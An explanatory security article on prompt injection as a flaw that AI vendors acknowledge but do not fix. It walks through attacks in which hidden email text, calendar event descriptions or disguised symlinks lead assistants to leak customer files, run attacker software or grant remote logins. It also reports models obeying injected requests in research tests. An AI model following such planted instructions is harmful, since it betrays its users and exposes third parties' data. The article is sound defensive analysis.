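# Security flaws that AI vendors acknowledge but do not fix: disclosure, remaining risk and who is responsible

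## What it means for a flaw to be acknowledged and left open

An acknowledged unfixed flaw is a security weakness that a vendor has confirmed, publicly or to the person who reported it, and that remains in a product still on sale. Ordinary software has always had such flaws. Products built on large language models (programs that generate text piece by piece and increasingly operate other software) share the flaw that text planted by an outsider can make the model follow that outsider's instructions. Companies buy these products anyway. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on the kind of open flaw they are accepting, because "known and not fixed" covers several situations that require very different work from the customer.

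### The normal patch cycle

Most flaws go through a standard sequence of steps. CERT/CC, the American coordination centre, sets them out in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, adapting them from an international standard. First, a researcher discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others in the queue. The vendor then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch, which is replacement code that removes the flaw. Next, the vendor publishes a security advisory describing the flaw, the affected versions and what customers should do. The flaw normally receives a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and often a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. Finally, the customer installs the patch.

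For the customer's security team, this cycle is largely bookkeeping. A scanner matches the installed software against the CVE list, someone opens a ticket, and the ticket is closed when the patch is installed. This routine depends on a patch arriving. CERT/CC does allow for other outcomes, in which the vendor may offer a workaround and the customer may deploy "a fix or mitigation". CERT/CC's *Remediation Level* describes an official fix as a complete solution from the vendor that eliminates the vulnerability. A mitigation reduces the chance of a successful attack, or the damage from it, but leaves the flaw in place. When a vendor acknowledges a flaw but doesn't fix it, the flaw is confirmed and then, at best, mitigated.

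### An assistant that reads email

Suppose an insurance company gives its claims staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email, drafts and sends replies, and looks up customer records. A model provider trains the language model. A product vendor builds the assistant around that model, connects it to the inbox and sets rules for what the model may do. The insurer, as the operator, buys the product and decides which mailboxes and databases the assistant can reach. The claims handler who types requests is the user. One company can have two of these roles, as when a model provider sells its own assistant. The policyholders whose records are in the database have none of these roles, though a security flaw could harm them most.

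The assistant can do more than chat because its model can call tools, which are functions in ordinary software, such as a database search or a command to send an email. The model writes a request, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model produces the next step. A language model that takes actions in this way is called an agent. Many products connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard started by the AI company Anthropic, so the insurer doesn't have to commission a special connector for each database.

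Now suppose a stranger emails the claims inbox. Beneath an ordinary complaint, white text on a white background tells the assistant to look up another customer's file and send it to an outside address. When the handler asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant opens the message, and the model may follow the hidden instruction as though the handler had typed it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the assistant but writes something it will later read. The model is vulnerable because it does not separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview. An attack can do more harm when the assistant has tools, and David C advises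 designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. For the insurer, that means assuming an attacker could read every record the assistant can open and send messages to every address it can write to.

Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, although people often confuse the two. A claims handler who coaxes the assistant into explaining how to forge a medical certificate, against the vendor's rules, has jailbroken it. The user is the attacker in that case, and the vendor's rules are the target. In the prompt injection above, the attacker is a third party, and the user who only asked for a summary is a victim. The wording of the trick may be much the same in both cases, but the insurer can discipline an employee, whereas it has no control over an outside attacker.

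### Four statuses of an open flaw

In a hypothetical case, researchers report four problems with an AI assistant. The vendor confirms all four, but they remain a year later.

| Status | The position | Example in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No complete fix known | Nobody knows a change that would remove the flaw and leave the product able to do its job | Hidden text in an email still sometimes steers the model |
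| Intended behaviour | A fix exists, but the vendor declines it because the product is working as designed | The assistant sends replies without asking the handler to confirm |
| Outside the threat model | The vendor never undertook to withstand this attacker or this path | Someone who already controls the handler's laptop can rewrite the assistant's settings |
| Known issue awaiting a fix | The vendor accepts that the flaw needs repair and has committed to repairing it | The record search skips a permission check |

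An acknowledged flaw has no known complete fix if it would survive the vendor's best effort. If the vendor could fix it and has promised to, preferably by a stated date, it is a known issue awaiting a fix. If the vendor has refused, the classification depends on its reason. The vendor either holds that the product should behave this way or cites a threat model, which states the attackers, paths and harms the product is meant to withstand.

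Some of these answers have better evidence behind them than others. Outsiders can check whether a complete fix is known, because researchers publish defences and other researchers try to break them. Only the vendor can say what it intended, so it can easily call a flaw "intended behaviour" after someone reports it. An appeal to the vendor's threat model has the same weakness unless the vendor wrote the model down before the report arrived.

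A vendor can also fix one part of a reported flaw and leave another open. The model's tendency to follow instructions in the stranger's email has no complete fix, but the vendor may well be able to close the route by which the customer file leaves the company, by stopping the assistant from writing to outside addresses. The vendor can then truthfully announce a fix, though attackers will look for other routes. A customer who reads that a prompt injection flaw "has been fixed" therefore needs to know whether the fix applies to the route or to the underlying weakness.

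The standard vocabulary for security advisories is a poor fit for some of these cases. In February 2026 the standards body OASIS released for comment a draft of version 2.1 of the Common Security Advisory Framework, a machine-readable format for advisories (OASIS, 2026). The draft has seven categories of remedy. "Fix planned" matches a known issue awaiting a fix. "None available" covers only flaws with no remedy of any kind, and a vendor may not combine it with "mitigation" for the same product. A vendor would therefore have to list a flaw that safeguards reduce but nobody can remove as "mitigation", perhaps with "no fix planned", a label that OASIS associates chiefly with abandoned products. The draft has no separate remedy category for intended behaviour or threat-model exclusions.

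None of the four statuses describes a zero-day, which is a flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has had any time to prepare a fix, typically because the vendor does not yet know about it. The vendor does know about an acknowledged flaw, and customers can too if the vendor has disclosed it publicly. A flaw in an end-of-life product is also different, because the vendor may know exactly how to repair it but has stopped maintaining the product. The customer's remedy in that case is to move to a supported version, whereas the insurer's assistant is already the supported version.

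### Spectre as a test case

AI products are too new to show what happens to such a flaw over many years. Spectre, a flaw in computer processors, has a longer record because researchers disclosed it in January 2018, more than eight years ago.

When a program reaches a branch that depends on a value still being fetched from slow memory, a modern processor predicts which way the branch will go, runs ahead, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that this discarded work can leak secrets, although designers had assumed it was harmless. One of the attacks targets a program that checks whether a number falls within the bounds of a list before using it to read from that list. The attacker supplies valid numbers until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then supplies an invalid one that points to a secret byte.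 The processor runs ahead, reads the byte, and uses its value to pick a second memory location to load. When it detects the error, it discards the results, but the data from the second location stays in the cache, the processor's small store of recently used memory. The attacker then works out the byte by timing reads to find which location is fast.

Kocher and colleagues had no clean fix. A compiler could insert an instruction at every branch to block speculative execution, but this would severely slow programs. They described software and microcode countermeasures as "stop-gap measures" and said that sound solutions would require changes to processor design.

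An American advisory first stated that "fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware", according to Softpedia's *Security org provides awkward advice in CPU bug saga* (2018). That recommendation was gone a day later, according to VentureBeat (2018), which learned of the change from an Intel spokeswoman. The new text advised readers to apply updates that "mitigate these attacks". This advice was more useful, since few people could replace their processors and no sound replacement was on sale yet, but it didn't mention that the weakness would remain after the updates.

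Google's engineers reached a similar conclusion when they tried to protect the Chrome browser in software, as *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) reports. They knew of no comprehensive software mitigation, and found that hostile code could read all the memory in its own address space. So they stopped relying on the programming language to keep secrets from such code and moved Chrome's security model to process isolation, which keeps the secrets in a separate process. This left the flaw in place but reduced what it could expose.

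Since then, vendors have issued patches and researchers have found new attacks. In *TONTOU*, a 2026 paper from MIT, Trujillo and Yan describe this pattern at the chipmaker AMD. An attack called Retbleed broke the defence then in use, and AMD replaced that defence with jmp2ret. An attack called Inception broke jmp2ret, and AMD introduced saferet. Trujillo and Yan then broke saferet on AMD's Zen 2 processors, reading protected memory at 5.47 bytes per second and locating the file that holds the system's root password hash in five of ten attempts. Researchers have also broken Intel's defences. In *Branch Privilege Injection*, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi defeated protections that Intel had built into the hardware. The fix for that attack slowed one Intel processor by up to 2.7%, and software alternatives reduced performance by between 1.6% and 8.3%, according to the researchers' measurements, reported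 in HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*.

SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) describes processors from a newer chip family that are also open to all the major variants. Kovacs's *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (2026) reported another variant, Branch Target Reuse, in late September 2026. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* covers the same variant and says the original flaws "were eventually fixed". That is defensible for particular attacks, but Spectre flaws as a class have not been fixed.

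Spectre fits the status "no complete fix known" only because the definition requires a fix to leave the product able to do its job. A processor that never executed instructions speculatively would be immune to Spectre but too slow for most buyers. Whether a flaw counts as unfixable or as one the vendor declines to fix therefore depends partly on how much the fix would degrade the product, and vendors have some freedom to decide which description applies.

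The replies to Trujillo and Yan show how far vendors can differ over a single finding. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that AMD confirmed the behaviour and planned a patch, which it has since released. AMD's customers therefore had a known but unfixed issue for a few months. Arm, whose designs run most mobile phones, replied that the attack was a form of "passive leakage" that it does not "actively protect against", which places it outside the threat model. Intel confirmed the behaviour and paid the researchers a bounty, but considered no mitigation necessary, because practical exploitation "depends on many factors" and existing guidance already covered attacks of this type. "Intended behaviour" is the nearest of the four statuses, but it is not an exact fit, because Intel refused on the ground of low risk and did not call the behaviour intended or the attacker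 out of scope. Owners of Intel machines still have a flaw that the vendor knows about and has chosen not to fix, which limits the reassurance in Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* that this was no "unpatched zero-day".

### What carries over to AI

Prompt injection, like Spectre, comes from the mechanism that makes the product valuable. Prediction makes processors fast, and a language model can handle almost any request because it takes in instructions and documents as one stream of text. A patch for either flaw tends to block one method of attack without preventing others of the same kind, so containment has been the more durable response. Chrome's engineers assumed that hostile code would read whatever it could reach, so they moved secrets out of its reach. David C recommends the same approach for language models, using ordinary software to limit what the system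 can do once an attacker has steered the model.

The comparison understates the AI problem in other respects. Spectre mainly threatens people whose machines run an attacker's code, and a working attack takes expert knowledge of the particular processor. The stranger who writes to the insurer needs an email account and some persistence. Kocher and colleagues also note that Spectre lets an attacker read memory but not alter it, whereas an injected instruction can send a message or change a record if the assistant has a tool for that.

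The sacrifice needed for immunity also differs. Processor makers could in principle give up speed for safety, and engineers can measure the loss in percentage points. An operator can be sure that no incoming email will steer its assistant only by keeping the assistant away from incoming email, which would defeat the insurer's purpose in buying one for its claims staff. David C accepts this consequence, writing that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

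## Why prompt injection has no complete fix in current models

The case for calling prompt injection unfixable starts from how language models take in text. It has four steps:

1. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts text.
2. Nothing in the model enforces a boundary between the two.
3. Training, marking and filtering make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but they change only the likelihood.
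4. No vendor can therefore guarantee that the model will ignore every instruction an outsider plants.

This conclusion concerns the model. A product also contains ordinary software, which may be able to give guarantees that the model cannot.

### The comparison with SQL injection

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) bases his version of the argument on a contrast with SQL injection, a flaw that web developers have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the insurer's website has a box for a policy number, and its software pastes whatever the visitor types into a half-written SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can end the insurer's command early and add another, perhaps one that lists every policyholder. The database runs it because the pasted text has become part of the command.

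Developers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries. The developer sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The command's structure is settled before the text arrives, so the database treats any SQL typed into the box as a policy number and finds no match. The developer doesn't have to predict how attackers will word their input. Adoption was still slow. David C puts the peak of SQL injection attacks at around 2010, after which better defaults made them rare.

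Parameterised queries work because a database executes commands but only stores or compares values. David C argues that a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The insurer's developer cannot pass an email to the model "as a value", because a prompt has no placeholder that the model handles under different rules.

David C therefore puts prompt injection in another old category, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its authority by someone who has less. The claims assistant fits because it can open every customer's file and the stranger who emails it cannot. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it does not inherently distinguish the stranger's words from the handler's. He judges, without offering a proof, that prompt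 injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

### Labels inside a single sequence

A model receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, but products normally add markers that show where the vendor's rules end and where the user's request or a tool's output begins. These markers give the model some information about who wrote what. However, they are also tokens, and an attacker may try to forge them.

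A standard model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is the same whether the developer or an attacker wrote the token. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compares a collection of system prompts (the standing rules that developers write for a model) with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. An attacker can therefore write instructions using most of the same tokens that developers use.

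They also compared the internal states that system prompts and chat messages produced in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The states differed more in the early-middle layers than at the input, then became more similar again towards the output. The model therefore seems to form some internal distinction between the two, but they differ in subject and style as well as origin, and the measurement cannot separate those causes.

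The security problem is that nothing forces the model to act on the distinction. The stranger's tokens have to influence the output for the assistant to summarise the email, but the architecture doesn't confine that influence to the wording of the summary, so it can also affect the choice of tools. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, made the same diagnosis at a 2026 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). His employer has an interest in the problem, but his account agrees with David C's.

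### Training, marking and filtering

Training is the most direct way to teach a model whose instructions take priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares earlier models to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. It proposes training models on conflicting instructions until they defer to the more privileged source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking into five levels. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), which reviews these methods, puts the success rate of the instruction hierarchy at around 95% on its best benchmark and 72% on its worst. The original experiments used GPT-3.5, so those figures are weak evidence of how often a current model fails, but they do show that training yields a success rate rather than a guarantee.

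A trained ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a model more inclined to obey any text the surrounding software labels as privileged. If the insurer's software mislabels an email as a user request, a well-trained model may be easier to misdirect than a poorly trained one.

Training a model to resist prompt injection may not protect it against attacks unlike those covered in training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested Llama-3.3-70B and SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. On 4,300 emails with injections that people had written for a public challenge, neither model sent a message it should not have. The researchers then used ordinary business emails that asked for an acknowledgement, while the user had asked only for a summary. Some of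 these emails falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim, and SecAlign to 88.2%. Without the claim, Llama replied to 49.8% and SecAlign to 85.1%, so the false claim does not fully explain the difference between the models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training suppressed responses to typical attack wording without teaching it what the user had authorised.

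Marking the untrusted text takes less work because it leaves the model unchanged. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tried three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In the simplest, the software puts special symbols before and after the document and tells the model to obey nothing between them. Datamarking places a symbol between all the words, so that no stretch of the document looks like normal text. The third version encodes the whole document in base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits, which a capable model can decode as it reads.

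Hines and colleagues planted a simple attack in 1,000 synthetic documents, an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword, and measured how often the model followed it. When GPT-3.5 summarised the documents, delimiters roughly halved that rate, and datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%. Encoding cut it to 0.0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions about a document, but GPT-3.5 performed poorly on ordinary tasks with encoded text, and only GPT-4 handled it well. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them.

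These results are good, but the attacks targeted models from 2023 and did not adapt to the defence. Hines and colleagues also admit that they do not clearly understand why marking helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Google's Gemini team, partly explains this by reporting that inserting symbols every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an attack. If so, the marks may help less by showing the model where text came from than by making the attack harder to read.

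Hines and colleagues compare their method to the telephone network when it carried control tones on the same line as the conversation. Engineers moved the tones to other frequencies, which stopped accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to generate the tones and made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies ended the fraud by sending control signals over a separate channel. Hines and colleagues wanted a similar separate channel for language models but saw no straightforward way to build one with current architectures.

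Filters try to catch the attack before the model reads it, but many are language models themselves and also make mistakes. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is a failure by security standards because attackers will look for the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent a hundred emails would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A fixed blocklist is certain to catch the exact wording it contains, but attackers can rephrase. Pant and colleagues note that researchers have broken many published defences within weeks.

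### Building the separation into the model

If labels in the text are too weak, a designer could put them somewhere the attacker cannot write. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small change to the model. The software that assembles the prompt marks which tokens are data, and the model rotates the embedding of each of those tokens by 90 degrees. The word "send" is then represented by different numbers in the handler's request and in the stranger's email. The stranger cannot change how the model represents their words by typing markers into the email.

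Zverev and colleagues added ASIDE to models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. They compared these models with standard ones that used delimiters and a warning. ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. To check that ASIDE's rotation of the embeddings was responsible, they restored the normal embeddings for the injected words only. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often.

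A further test shows why the rates stayed above zero. In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer. The model had information about each token's origin that the attacker could not forge, yet it still followed some injections. It learned in training how to respond to that information, so its response remains a matter of probability, whereas a database does not have to learn to treat the parameters of a parameterised query as data.

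ASIDE dates from 2025, and its published tests cover small models in single exchanges. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still treats stronger separation, including typed regions of the prompt and blocks of text that the model cannot execute, as a direction for research. It adds that delimiters and role labels "do not create a hard security boundary". In August 2026, Red Hat called ASIDE promising but not yet perfect.

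Fully separating instructions from data might not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that hostile data can still corrupt the details an agent passes to its tools, even if the agent never follows an outside instruction. For example, a false bank account number in an invoice isn't an instruction, but it could cause an agent to pay the wrong account.

### What the impossibility results prove

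Several researchers have tried to formalize the argument mathematically. None of their proofs shows that prompt injection is unfixable in general, although their papers' titles and abstracts can suggest it.

Pant and colleagues come closest to formalising the four steps. They define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control, which requires that two outside texts with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions about refusing, calling tools and writing to memory. Adding a string of meaningless characters to an email, for instance, should never change whether the assistant opens a file. Their proof has two main parts. One concerns how well any detector could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

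*P* = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of representations have identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap. Any overlap means some error. The other part is that training covers finitely many texts, while there are endless ways to rewrite a text without changing its meaning, so good behaviour in training cannot certify good behaviour on the rest.

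Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, the overlap in the model's deeper layers. They also go too far in the last step of the proof, where they conclude that the model will get some decision wrong because training cannot guarantee the right decision on an unseen text. A model could in principle be right every time without anyone being able to show it. The sound part of the result is that training alone provides no guarantee, which is essentially step four of the informal argument. The theorem also does not cover models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or any product in which outside software decides whether a tool may run.

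*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It shows that if the space of prompts has no gaps, no wrapper can be continuous, preserve usefulness and make every prompt safe. Let *f*(*x*) be a score for how badly the model behaves on prompt *x*, and call the prompt safe if the score is below a threshold τ. A wrapper *D* preserves usefulness if it leaves safe prompts alone, so that *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < τ. It is continuous if similar prompts get similar rewrites. Suppose we move gradually from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. The wrapper changes nothing while the prompts are safe. Because it is continuous, it cannot jump to a different rewrite at the edge of the safe region, so it also leaves the prompt at the edge unchanged. That prompt scores exactly τ, so it is still unsafe after the wrapper has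 been applied.

A computer has checked the proof, so the deduction is very probably sound, but its relevance to real products is limited. The basic theorem shows only that a borderline prompt remains unrepaired. Proving that clearly unsafe prompts also remain requires the score to rise more steeply near the borderline than the wrapper can lower it. The basic theorem also assumes that prompts form a continuous space, whereas real prompts are separate strings. Bhatt and colleagues give a version for separate strings, in which a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must turn some different prompts into the same one and so lose information. The theorem does not cover a filter that rejects a suspicious email. Bhatt and colleagues state that it also does not cover training, changes to the model, checks on its output or human review.

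Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a different argument, which doesn't depend on how the model works. Suppose an assistant reads an email saying that the head of claims has approved a payment. The approval may be real or an attacker may have made it up, and the assistant can't check. Because it sees the same thing in both cases, it must pay with the same probability *p*. It therefore wrongly refuses a genuine request with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly pays an attacker with probability *p*. These error rates always add up to 1, so a stricter policy reduces wrongful payments only by refusing more genuine requests.

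This proof is simple and convincing, but it applies only where two such indistinguishable cases exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that this depends on what the assistant can verify. Access to the insurer's record of approvals would remove the ambiguity in this example. The same limit applies to anyone who acts on unverified claims, including a human claims handler with the same email and no way to check it. The hidden white text in the stranger's email, by contrast, exploits a weakness that human readers mostly don't share.

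None of the three results shows that every product built on a language model must be vulnerable to prompt injection. The general claim that current models have no complete fix is based on David C's structural argument and on a record of defences that lower the attack rate but don't reliably bring it to zero.

### A secure system around an insecure model

Engineers often build dependable systems from undependable parts. A bank doesn't need incorruptible clerks if no clerk can release a large payment alone. Similarly, an assistant could be safe even if its model follows every planted instruction, provided that ordinary software decides which of the model's actions to allow. If that is possible, the four-step argument is correct about models but applies much less to products than it first appears to.

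The best-known attempt is CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It extends an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a second model, without tools, does the reading. Suppose a claims handler types, "Find the garage's address in this customer's latest email and send the garage our repair form." CaMeL would process the request as follows.

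1. A planner, which is a language model, reads the handler's sentence and the list of available tools. It does not see the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: fetch the email, extract an address from it, fetch the form, send the form to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and records that the text came from outside the company.
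3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined reader, a second language model that has no tools. The reader returns an email address, which the interpreter stores under a name such as "address". The planner never sees the contents.
4. The interpreter notes that the address came from the outside email and so deserves no more trust than the email does. CaMeL attaches tags called capabilities to each value, recording its source and who may read it.
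5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks a rule that people have written in advance, for example that a recipient must be on the insurer's list of garages. If the address fails the check, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the handler to approve it.

Suppose the email also contains hidden text asking for another customer's file. The quarantined reader may try to comply, but it has no tool for opening files, and the planner's program contains no such step. A cleverer attacker would ask the reader to return the attacker's own address instead of the garage's. Willison acknowledges that his original design could not stop this, because the program sends a message to whatever address the reader returns. In CaMeL, the tag shows where the address came from, and the rule blocks the message.

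Two later papers define precisely what such a system guarantees. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent whose plan is fixed before it reads anything untrusted. The real agent is secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the reference agent would not also reveal. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) applies the same comparison to actions. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. The reference plan has only one payment step, so if the real agent pays twice, the injection must have caused the extra payment.

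The guarantee has limits even when everything works. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper on these designs, warns that injected text can still change what an email says, though not whether the agent sends one. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for agents, CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is honest and the rules are correct, and it does not rule out side channels, indirect signs from which an attacker can infer a secret. CaMeL's designers, quoted by Willison, say that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved". They point to the work of writing and maintaining the rules, and to users who tire of approval requests and start agreeing to everything.

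### What the protection costs

The CaMeL paper claimed that its system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Independent reruns support the claim about security but are much less favourable about usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's published code on the whole benchmark, and none of 629 attack attempts succeeded. With no attack present, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks. SecureClaw's own rival system completed 59, but it let a small number of attacks through in the security tests. Because the paper was promoting that rival and had altered CaMeL's code to fit its test, 29 may understate what a well-tuned version can do.

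*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents a competing system, compares CaMeL with and without its rule checks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5, so splitting the planner from the reader was evidently not enough to stop them. With the checks on, every attack failed, but task completion collapsed because the rules also blocked legitimate work.

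Some of the loss arises because the planner must write a program to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add full descriptions of these formats before CaMeL performed reasonably, though it describes this as a modest, one-off job. The same approach is harder to apply where an agent's actions have no fixed format. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on coding agents that type free-form commands, and it barely changed the attack success rate. The paper limits that finding to its own adaptation. Still, a customer who hears that a product uses "a CaMeL-style design" does not yet know whether it carries CaMeL's guarantee.

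Better documentation cannot recover the rest of the loss. The garage's true address reaches the insurer in an outside email, just as an attacker's would, so the interpreter gives both the same tag. If the garage is new, the assistant must stop and ask. The problem is harder when a user tells the agent to read a file and do what it says, as in one AgentDojo task. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, the planner handled this task by writing a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, so attacks succeeded when the rules were off. The paper observes that four independent systems fail on much the same few cases, and takes these to be a limit of the whole approach.

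### What "unfixable" can mean

Applied to the model, "unfixable" means nobody knows how to make a current language model reliably ignore planted instructions while still letting it read the text that contains them. The evidence for this limit is strong but falls short of a proof, and a different architecture could remove it. When a vendor acknowledges the limit in its own model, competitors' models have it too.

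Applied to a product, the word usually means that a fix would remove more function than the vendor is willing to give up. If the insurer's vendor blocked every message to an address outside the insurer's records, the assistant could no longer write to a new garage without a person's approval. An insurer might readily accept that, but a vendor that promotes its assistant as able to handle the inbox unaided might not. As with Spectre, the vendor therefore has some say in whether the flaw counts as having no complete fix.

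Sometimes a user wants the assistant to act on what a stranger has written, and nobody can check whether it is true. Neither restricting the model nor perfectly separating instructions from data would solve this problem. An insurer already faces the same risk when its human staff handle claims, and manages it with spending limits, second signatures and calls to a phone number it has on file.

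## The reasons vendors give for not fixing a flaw

Because of the limits of current models, a vendor cannot guarantee that its assistant will never follow a stranger's instructions, but ordinary software can close many of the routes from those instructions to a stolen file or a hijacked computer. Vendors that decline to close a particular route tend to answer that the user granted permission, that the product is behaving as intended, or that they already know about the issue. Most of the researchers who dispute these answers work for companies that sell protection against such flaws. Their tests can still be sound, but their counts and severity scores need checking. Vendors also have an incentive to reject reports, because they then avoid fixing the flaw and paying a bounty.

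### "The user granted permission"

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant program for personal computers, lets users add extensions, which are MCP servers packaged for one-click installation. One extension might read a Google calendar, and another might run commands on the computer. On 9 February 2026, LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described how an attacker could get from the calendar extension to the one that runs commands.

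The attacker puts an event on the user's calendar with a dull title and a description that says to download and run some software. The user later asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude treats the description as the task and passes it to the extension that runs commands, which runs the attacker's software on the user's computer. LayerX, a browser security company, reports that no confirmation prompt appeared. These extensions also run without a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can access, so the attacker could read files and stored passwords or change system settings.

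LayerX says that the flaw affects 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users, but it doesn't say how many of those users have the pair of extensions that its attack needs, one that reads outside text and one that runs commands. LayerX's own researcher, Roy Paz, gave the flaw its CVSS severity score of 10.0, the maximum, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A score of 10.0 implies that the attack needs no action from the victim, whereas the demonstration begins with the user typing a request. For someone who has both kinds of extension, the damage could still be as bad as LayerX describes.

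Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It described the feature as a local development tool and said users choose which MCP servers to run and what to let them do. A spokesperson later told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack works only on someone who has "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with any other third-party software.

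Part of this dispute is factual. If the spokesperson is right, a user who keeps the prompts on would see a request to run a command before anything happened. LayerX does not say whether its test user had turned the prompts off.

Anthropic's comparison with third-party software is only partly apt. Installing a program that can run any command is a serious risk, and no vendor can make such a program harmless. But people are usually careful about new software because it may be malicious. In LayerX's attack, both extensions can work exactly as advertised, so a user who inspected each one separately would find nothing wrong. The danger arises because the model connects them, and Anthropic supplies both the model and the program that allows the connection.

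A user who consents to each tool separately has therefore not consented to their combination. Someone with ten extensions has made ten decisions, but one extension's output can become another's input in 10 × 9 = 90 ways, none of which the user has reviewed. Few people would guess that letting an assistant read their calendar and run commands also lets anyone who can send them a meeting invitation run commands.

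Even without a better model, the software around the model could record when outside text has entered a conversation and, from then on, ask the user before running any command. This would be a crude version of the rule checks in CaMeL. LayerX similarly asks for explicit consent at least once before calendar data reaches a tool that can execute code. Such checks would interrupt users more often, and some users switched off the prompts to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a user who understood that choice, but it doesn't cover someone who agreed to two useful tools without realising what they could do together. In June 2026, LayerX's page still described the flaw as unfixed.

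### Approval of a misleading prompt

The permission argument should be strongest when the product asks about the harmful action itself and the user says yes. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, tested this situation in six AI coding assistants. The attack uses a symbolic link, which looks like an ordinary file but redirects anything written to it to another file. An attacker publishes a software project containing a link called "project_settings.json", which leads to the list of people who may log in to the user's computer remotely. The project includes instructions for the assistant to add a line to the settings file. If the assistant does so, the attacker can log in.

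| Product | What the user saw | The vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the change | Fixed in May 2026, with a CVE in June |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's harmless name | Fixed, with a CVE, in June 2026 |
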